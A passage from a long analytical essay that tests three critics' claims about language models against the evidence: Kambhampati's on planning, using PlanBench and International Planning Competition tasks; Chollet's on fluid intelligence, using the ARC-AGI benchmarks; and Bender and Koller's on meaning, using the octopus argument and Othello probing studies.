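The first serious challenge to that claim was o1. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the preview version in September 2024. It solved nearly all the plain problems, 52.8% of the problems with misleading names, where no ordinary language model had reached 5%, and 37.3% of those with random strings for names.

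o1 did much worse on bigger problems. The group wrote 110 without any renaming, each with 6 to 20 blocks and requiring at least 20 steps, and o1 solved 23.6% of them. They also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a goal that no plan could achieve. o1 correctly identified 27 of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and produced unworkable plans for the other 54. One answer included the justification that a block counted as being on another even with a third block between them.

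o1 was also more expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Kambhampati's group spent almost $1,900 on the experiments in under a week. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems, plain or renamed, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

The 52.8% is the most important of these figures because the group had used renaming to distinguish planning from remembering, and o1 solved more than half of the renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted the result. They described earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as an "approximate reasoner", which put o1 outside their claim.

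The group's writing before September 2024 gives mixed evidence on whether this narrowed the original claim. They had specified language models working by themselves, and their argument about computing time applied best to models that answered immediately. They had also offered PlanBench as a way to measure progress, which suggests they thought progress was possible.

Kambhampati's argument that language models do approximate retrieval included no exception for better training. He had written in March 2024 that nothing in the way the models are trained or used suggested "principled reasoning", and he had dismissed further training on planning problems as memorisation. Someone who read this in the summer of 2024 would not have expected an extra stage of training to raise the score on renamed problems from almost nothing to more than half. The group therefore narrowed its claim, but did so openly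 and within days of the result.

Kambhampati was arguably right about the value of external checkers. He and his colleagues had written that plans approved by an external checker would make better training data than plans a model had approved itself. As far as outsiders can tell, checkers were most valuable for training reasoning models, which could then solve many problems without one.

### The 360 new tasks

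A much harder test came from outside the group. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with some of the best conventional planners, and a later revision added newer models. The test used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include moving passengers in an elevator, painting floor tiles, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

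These tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, where no problem has more than five blocks or needs more than 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the task in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked the plan, and any error counted as a failure.

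| System | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
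| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was compared with strong planners, since Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much. It solved four more of the delivery tasks with random names than with normal ones, which suggests that luck affects the scores by at least a few tasks. It was also much stronger in some domains than in others, solving 44 of the sandwich tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

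The results with random names matter more for Kambhampati's claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its score when random names replaced meaningful ones, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter and R1 about 40%. All three still use the meanings of words to some extent, but the strongest models no longer collapse as GPT-4 did in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues.

Gemini may have succeeded because it recognised the disguised domains. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning traces and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. Memories of similar tasks may have helped it there. In the other four domains they found no sign of recognition, yet Gemini solved only seven fewer tasks when they were disguised, the same drop as in the four it recognised. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain most of its success. The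 evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might draw on a similar task without mentioning it in the trace.

The conventional planners still need much less computing power. They run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan when one exists, so anyone who depends on the result still needs a checker. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

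Even so, the result is strong evidence against the broad claim that language models cannot produce valid plans on their own. Kambhampati and colleagues had used renamed problems as their best evidence for that claim, and several models now solve much bigger ones. The narrower claim holds up better, since GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved only 20 tasks with normal names and none with random ones. Kambhampati was largely right about these tasks if "language model" means a model like GPT-4.1, but wrong if the term includes reasoning models.

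### Kambhampati in 2026

In September 2024 Kambhampati would not have counted reasoning models as language models. By July 2026, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he was calling them language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". He readily accepted that they work. Asked about an OpenAI model that had solved a famous problem in geometry, he said, "We are in wondrous times."

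He disputes the usual explanation. He now thinks that reasoning models also do approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the trace to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. In his view, it fills the prompt with text that makes a correct answer more likely to come next, and that text need not describe any actual reasoning. He points to experiments in which models did just as well with irrelevant traces. That month he also gave a talk called *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* at a workshop on planning (Kambhampati, 2026).

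This reinterpretation has a basis in his earlier writing. In March 2024 he said he wanted to know whether language models did principled reasoning, and that correct answers from memory and pattern-finding would not count. But his new description of reasoning models removes the exemption his group had given o1. If reasoning models are language models, then some language models can plan by themselves in his own field's sense of producing a valid sequence of actions. His remaining claim is about how they do it.

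The approximate retrieval hypothesis has also become harder to test. It originally implied that renaming everything in a problem should ruin a model's performance, as it did for GPT-4. Now it has to account for a model whose performance barely drops after renaming. Kambhampati can say that such a model retrieves the steps of a procedure instead of a particular answer. That may be true, but a system that can retrieve the right procedure, apply it to unfamiliar names and carry it out for hundreds of steps is doing much of what people ordinarily mean by planning.

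The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, which the Quanta interview does not discuss, contains some support for each side. Language models did especially well in domains where the same few actions repeat, as expected if they had absorbed common patterns. But Gemini's traces for Blocksworld often describe a general method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. Kambhampati doubts that the models usually learn such methods. He expects them to fail beyond an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps they can follow that depends on their training, though he acknowledges that the limit seems to be higher for newer models. A model that had learned the Blocksworld method should be able to continue until it ran out of room to write. If it had only absorbed examples, its success rate should drop soon after the problems became longer than those it trained on,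 whose length only the developers know.

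## François Chollet: language models lack fluid intelligence

François Chollet had created the neural network library Keras and was an engineer at Google when he published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles for measuring it. The strongest version of his claim is that language models have an enormous number of skills and can combine them usefully, but cannot work out a new skill for a problem unlike those in their training. Like Kambhampati, he had a test before language models could solve much of it. They have since done well on that test and on two successors that he and his colleagues designed to be harder.

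### Skill and intelligence

AI researchers had usually measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that such skill is a sign of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program may play well without being good at learning, because its developers can write the skill in by hand or let the program practice without limit. He therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks".

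The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. In simplified form, each task contributes:

*skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the simplest program that performs perfectly in training would have to change to handle the test.

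Suppose two programs learn to play a game equally well. In this invented example, both reach a skill of 1 and start with priors of 0.1, and the game's generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first program needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs 0.9, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The first counts as twice as intelligent on this game because it needed less experience to reach the same skill.

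Chollet illustrated generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. A program is trained on two points, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but it gives the wrong label for the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concluded that finding the simplest rule for past data isn't enough for intelligence.

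Chollet measured information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score. He presented his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research and said that others might be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a commentary written as a dialogue, praises it as a research guide but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiently.

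The formula has no term for computing power, though Chollet mentioned that others might want to add efficiency in computing power, time and energy. By his definition, a system that takes a week to reach an answer from three examples is as intelligent as one that reaches the same answer from them in a second.

### A puzzle about a red object and a blue one

Chollet's definition came with a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown in about three demonstrations. Each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after". The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid, with the right size and every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts.

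In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. Here is a simplified version on a single row of eight cells:

| | Red starts in cell | Blue stays in cell | Red ends in cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Demonstration 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Test | 2 | 5 | ? |

"Red moves four cells to the right" fits the first demonstration but not the second, where red moves one cell to the left. "Red moves towards blue and stops when they touch" fits both, so the answer is cell 4. People find this easy partly because they see the coloured cells as objects that can move and bump into each other. Chollet called such assumptions *core knowledge*, which also covers goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He tried to make puzzles that required no other knowledge, such as language or facts from school. He also kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers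 couldn't write solutions to them in advance.

A score on ARC is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. The test controls for priors and experience only through its design, by giving everyone the same few demonstrations and requiring little knowledge. Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and a language model trained on much of the internet has more. The best defence of using ARC on language models is that only relevant priors count in Chollet's formula, and knowing French history doesn't help solve the puzzles. But the internet also contains ARC puzzles and many discussions of how to solve them.

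### A library of stored programs

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up their models enormously in between. That small gain made ARC some of the best evidence that scaling was missing something.

In a mid-2024 interview, Chollet described a language model as a large store of small programs for handling text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves programs that fit and recombines them. He argued that scaling adds programs, which makes the model useful for more kinds of familiar problem but no better at writing a program it lacks. He concluded that language models were not a route to AGI.

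Chollet's claim that language models retrieve procedures resembles Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, but is harder to refute with new examples. A model that retrieves procedures should be able to solve a new problem of a familiar kind, so only success on an unfamiliar *kind* of problem counts against this claim. That is why Chollet gave every ARC puzzle a different rule.

In the same interview, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because the industry had put so much of its effort into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted the remark on 3 October 2026, when it was more than two years old. GPT-6 Astra had come out a month earlier, so a reader could easily mistake the remark for a comment on that model. Nobody can check the claim directly, since that would require knowing what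 researchers would have done without ChatGPT. It fits poorly with Chollet's later forecasts, in which he expected AGI sooner than he had before.

### o3 and the first test

In December 2024 a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

In a statement that day, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had. He wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

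Two obvious objections to the score are weak by the standards Chollet set in 2019. The first is that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but Chollet had assumed that test-takers would have those puzzles and doubted that practising on them would help people much. The second is that the better result took a huge amount of computing, but he had left computing out of his formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)*, a survey of work on the benchmarks, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for his emphasis on efficiency. But the survey compares costs, whereas he had defined efficiency by how much information a system needs to learn a skill.

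In a January 2025 post that Willison also collected, Chollet added that people didn't appreciate how simple the test was. He called it "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". In his view, a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Passing meant that a system had non-zero fluid intelligence, but he didn't think it showed much about how intelligent the system was.

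Chollet's "non-zero" was an important concession, though it sounds grudging. Six months earlier, he had treated the lack of this ability as the reason language models couldn't lead to AGI. He could still say that o3 wasn't a language model in his sense, and his contrast between o3 and the GPT models suggests that view. But that reply has the same weakness as Kambhampati's exemption for o1.

### The second test lasted sixteen months

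ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the coloured grids and the few demonstrations, but added more puzzles in which several rules interact or the right rule depends on the context. The designers also wanted to stop systems from succeeding by trying vast numbers of candidate solutions. In May, o3 scored 3.0%. Such a low score is much easier to explain if o3 had only a little fluid intelligence than if it had as much as a human.

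Chollet's target was now slightly different. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* covers a talk in which he argued that developers had got as far as they could by making models bigger. He pointed to GPT-4.5, a very large model that did badly on the ARC tests. He proposed instead a system that writes a program for each new problem from reusable parts and adds useful new parts to its library. The Decoder reports that he started a research lab, Ndea, to build one.

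The abstract of Chollet's (2025) talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* is more specific: "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." This narrows the claim to pretraining, much as Marcus narrowed his to "pure scaling", and leaves room for a language model to gain fluid intelligence in later training.

The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. ARC Prize named "refinement loops" as the year's main theme. These are methods in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 issue of his newsletter, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

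How much a score on ARC-AGI-2 shows about fluid intelligence depends on how the developers prepared. Chollet said in February 2026 that the big labs had targeted the test directly. Training a model on thousands of similar puzzles can make an unfamiliar kind of problem familiar, and Chollet had warned in 2019 that a good test should not let anyone raise a score this way. A model may also solve a puzzle without finding a rule that it can reuse in closely related cases. *PotARCin (2026)* examines this possibility, and a Santa Fe study of shortcuts raises a similar doubt.

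### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players have to work out the rules, the controls and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize says the games require four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The earlier tests supplied all the information at the start, so they couldn't measure whether a system could find it on its own.

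The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions had solved all 135 games. It also explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI took 100, it gets 1%. Beating the human earns no bonus, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

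This test is the closest of the three to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, because the number of actions roughly measures experience. Counting actions also makes the scores easy to misread. Alberto took GPT-5.6's 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but a model could finish every level and still score low if it took enough unnecessary actions.

The human baseline also varies. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's analysis of Astra uses the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to beat.

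At launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize later revised its results and put Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Alberto and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) give most of the later scores:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
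| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised came from a run with OpenAI's own features, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize had good reason to keep the standard harness simple. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first result came from the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

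The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or more than $190 a game even if it covered all 135 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. With reasoning set lower, to medium, Astra scored only 38.6% but the run cost more, at $48,090, presumably because weaker reasoning led it to make more moves.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to still need more actions than people even when it could finish the games. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median player, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong. It now thinks that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has understood a game.

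The way Astra played fits part of Chollet's theory. In 2019 he thought a successful solver would probably write small programs in a special-purpose language, similar to Astra's symbolic shorthand. But he expected researchers to build core knowledge into that language by hand, and believed this was critical to progress. If Astra learned its shorthand through training, Chollet has the same problem as Marcus.

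### Ten years, five years, the early 2030s

In August 2025 Chollet said that his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from about ten years to five. In a March episode of the podcast Lightcone (2026), he put AGI in the early 2030s, which is no earlier than the 2030 date implied by his previous estimate. He had shortened his timeline without concluding that language models would lead to AGI. According to the podcast's summary, he argued that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach.

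Chollet's expectations for the test changed more clearly. In February 2026 he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year if the big labs targeted it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in April he told Fast Company that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI. The best models were still scoring below 1% when he said this.

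After Astra's release in September, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. He thought the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Forum users quoted this post and the one from February in a discussion under a comment by intenex. One of them objected that predicting a year for something that took six months was hardly a dramatic miss. That seems fair, but it makes the February forecast more revealing, because someone who thought language models had no fluid intelligence wouldn't have expected them to master a test of it within a year.

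Pixel Magazine reported that Chollet had also brought forward his forecast for AGI. His post, as forum users copied it, is about how soon models would master the test, so the magazine may have read more into it than he meant. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relied on caveats that ARC Prize had published in September, and Afifi-Sabet drew on material from 2024. Neither piece is evidence that he changed his mind again.

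### The wording of 2019

Each time models have mastered an ARC test, or come close, Chollet and his colleagues have offered a harder one. His critics call this moving the goalposts, since someone who can always write another test never has to admit defeat. Chollet replies that passing ARC was necessary for AGI but never sufficient.

Much of what Chollet wrote in 2019 supports him. He called ARC a work in progress, planned to keep adding puzzles, and admitted that nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else. He suggested an interactive version that would score test-takers by how much feedback they needed, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 became. He also addressed the complaint about moving goalposts before anyone could make it about ARC. He argued that skill at a task such as chess had never demonstrated intelligence in a machine, so denying that a chess program was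 intelligent did not change the standard.

But Chollet made an exception for tasks that require acquiring new skills across a broad range, and he designed ARC to be that kind of task. He predicted that people would be able to program a human-level ARC solver with a few demonstrations. It would then do a wide range of tasks that normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence", over a scope close to that of human thought, which is much more than non-zero fluid intelligence. He also described many of the puzzles as "intellectually challenging" in 2019, and he called ARC the most basic test possible only after o3's result.

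The reply is accurate about AGI, since Chollet never said that solving ARC would prove it, but it leaves out how much he had expected a solution to mean. He warned that these expectations were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect", and they now look too high. Models that score over 90% on the first two tests are more capable than almost anyone expected in 2019, but even leading models failed Epoch AI's trial on office work. In 2024 Chollet also took a score of 5% on ARC as a sign of what language models could never do. Their successors passed within two years.

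*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* raises a separate worry that a definition of AGI built so closely around one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this, since a model now has to explore games as well as complete grids. ARC Prize concedes that the games are still far simpler and more predictable than the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said at the test's launch that mastering it would not prove AGI.

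ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says that its tests measure the remaining gap between current AI and that standard, which implies that the series should end when nobody can find a task that people learn easily and AI doesn't. For the next test, it is exploring open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people can't do either on demand. If the next test requires them, a low score will no longer mean that the model lacks something ordinary people have, and it will be much harder to answer the complaint that critics change the standard as models improve.

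## Emily Bender and co-authors: language models do not understand

Kambhampati and Chollet each had a test that a language model could pass or fail. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, instead claims that a language model doesn't know what its words mean, however well it uses them. She and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made the full argument in the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018, and notes that Bender and Koller's paper won a prize at the conference where it appeared.

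### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or the bytes in a text file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They describe meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the speaker's intent, or what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window.

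The same expression can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" always has the same conventional meaning, but it can be a complaint or a request to shut the window. A listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses what they know about the speaker and the situation to work out the intent.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
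2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not reveal what they are related to.
4. So a model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the conclusion depends on the claim that expressions don't reveal what they are related to. That claim is obviously true of a single word, since the letters in "dog" don't suggest an animal, but it is much less obviously true of trillions of words. People mostly write about the world, so the world affects which sentences they write, and a large enough collection of sentences might reveal a lot about it.

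Bender and Koller illustrated the claim with computer code. They imagined a model trained on every Java program on GitHub but never shown what any program outputs, and thought it unreasonable to expect this model to run a new program and give the right result.

### The octopus and the bear

In their better-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

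O gets through small talk easily. Next, A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how well it works. O has never come across a rope or a coconut, so it can only give the sort of reply that B gave to similar messages. A might accept "Cool idea, great job!", but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough to notice it.

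The story is persuasive because it simply assumes that O has learned too little from listening. Someone who overheard years of messages about rope would learn that it ties things together, frays, and can pull but not push. Whether that is enough to give advice about a catapult depends on how much people say about rope and how well the listener draws conclusions. Even good advice would not settle the separate question of whether O *meant* rope when it used the word.

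### Three plus five

Bender and Koller made testable predictions. Weil, who profiled Bender for New York Magazine, wrote that the octopus paper was meant to show what language models can and cannot do. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the message about the bear and got no usable advice. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

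A few weeks before the conference, Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They reported that the model added two-digit numbers correctly every time after seeing some worked examples. GPT-3 had no reasoning training, tools or images, so it was the kind of system Bender and Koller meant, and their prediction about arithmetic was wrong.

Current chatbots also give A sensible advice about the bear, such as backing away slowly and using the sticks to look bigger. This is weaker evidence, because the training data includes hiking guides and, by now, the octopus paper. Bender and Koller chose a coconut catapult because it was new to both islanders, so unfamiliar problems are a better test. Gemini's success on planning tasks with random names and Astra's success on unfamiliar games both count against the prediction that language models would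 fail in new situations.

Models can now also predict what many programs will output. *CRUXEval* (Gu et al., 2024) tested this with short Python functions, and GPT-4 got 81% of the outputs right when it reasoned step by step. This does not refute Bender and Koller's Java example, because they excluded programs shown with their results from the training data, and the internet is full of such programs.

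None of these results refutes the thesis about meaning. If a model answered every question correctly, Bender could still say that it produced only form and that readers supplied the meaning. It is not a flaw in a philosophical claim that no score can refute it, but in the octopus story the thesis is also meant to explain why O would fail. If lacking meaning causes such failures, the models' successes are evidence that they have learned some meaning. If it doesn't, O's failure to help with the bear is not evidence for the thesis.

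### The stochastic parrot

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, gave the argument its slogan, "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as a system that haphazardly joins pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and no reference to meaning. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru lost her job there in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper.

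The 2021 claim went further than the one about the octopus in one respect. As quoted by the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026), the key passage includes the claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This can be read as a claim about what is inside the network, which researchers can examine.

Most of the paper, however, is about harm. Bender (2025) lists its warnings in a set of lecture slides:

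- Training large models costs a lot of energy and money, which harms the environment and shuts out researchers who can't afford it.
- Nobody properly documents the huge datasets, which over-represent dominant and often hostile points of view.
- The models can reproduce the prejudices in those datasets.
- Fluent text can mislead people.

The developers of GPT-2 collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited a survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. It recommended that developers first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and that they choose and document their data carefully instead of taking everything on the web.

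These warnings don't depend on the claim about understanding. A model that understood language would use just as much electricity, and it could still learn prejudices from its training text, as people do from what they read. Some of the warnings have held up well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, so that data is documented less well than GPT-2's was. Bender and colleagues also warned that readers would imagine a mind behind the text, and in 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

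The slogan now covers so many claims that it is hard to argue about. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal describes the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people often repeat the phrase without saying what the argument is. Manheim therefore wrote a paper that lists the possible arguments and judges each one separately.

### Can anything else supply the meaning?

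One reply is that words get at least part of their meaning from their relations to other words. Piantadosi and Hill defended this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Nobody has seen a unicorn, and "justice" doesn't name an object you can point to, yet people understand both words because they know how these ideas connect to others. A model could learn many such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill concluded that to find out whether it has, you have to study how its internal states relate to each other, because knowing how developers trained it isn't enough.

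Bender's best answer is that even the whole network of relations among words must be connected to something outside language. In a 2023 blog post, she asked readers to imagine being locked in the National Library of Thailand with only Thai books and no pictures or translations. A person who knows no Thai might learn which words go together without ever finding out what any of them refers to.

Patel and Pavlick tested how much grounding a language model needs in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They described small grids in text and gave GPT-3 a few examples of what a word such as "left" meant on them. GPT-3 could then often use related words, such as "right", correctly. This suggests that it had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and that a few examples could connect the whole set to a simple world. The grids were themselves text, though,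 so a strict defender of Bender and Koller could say that GPT-3 had still only related text to other text.

Others compare language models with people who lack a sense. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas pointed out in 2021 that Helen Keller developed rich concepts without sight or hearing. Bender (2026) calls the comparison dehumanising because it likens Deafblind people, on the basis of their disability, to something plainly not human. She found the same argument in a comment in Nature in February 2026. Her objection is moral and doesn't show that the argument is invalid. A more direct answer is that Keller learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other, so she had the link between words and things in the world that Bender and Koller say a model needs.

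Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data included some connection to the world, to the extent that the data represented what speakers intended. They doubted that a model trained on separate collections of text and photographs could say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Developers have since trained many models on pictures paired with their captions, and these models routinely answer such questions.

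Bender and Koller also considered unit tests, which are short pieces of code that specify what other code should output. They accepted that a system designed to interpret unit tests would have "partial grounding". Developers of reasoning models use unit tests in much the same way when they run a model's code and reward the model if the tests pass.

Training on human feedback is harder to classify. Bender and her co-authors wrote in their 2021 paper that training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, but this stage does involve a reader. Salvaggio broadly defends the paper but finds one of its claims hardest to accept, that the text doesn't reflect any model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry now adjusts the text to suit an imagined reader. Human feedback trains a model to give answers people like, but it provides little information about what the words refer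 to.

By its own terms, the 2020 argument no longer covers most leading models. This does not mean that they understand language, but critics now need a different argument to claim that they don't.

### A board the model never saw

The best-known evidence that a network can build a model of something outside its text comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves doesn't record these changes. If Black opens with D3, the white disc on D4 turns black, but the list contains only "D3".

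In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. They gave it no rules, no pictures and no indication that there was a board. It was trained only to predict the next move, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another network, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That network's predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, including in games with the missing opening.

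They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to predict from the first network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. A probe trained the same way on a network with random parameters was wrong about a quarter of the time.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network relied on this internal board, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then fit the altered position. Over 1,000 trials, its list of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the numbers alone. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game could produce.

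In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler description of the network's internal board. The original probe had to be fairly complex, which raised the suspicion that it was computing part of the board itself rather than reading it from the network. They showed that a very simple probe succeeds if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. This is a natural way for the network to keep track of the board, because it predicts moves for both sides in turn.

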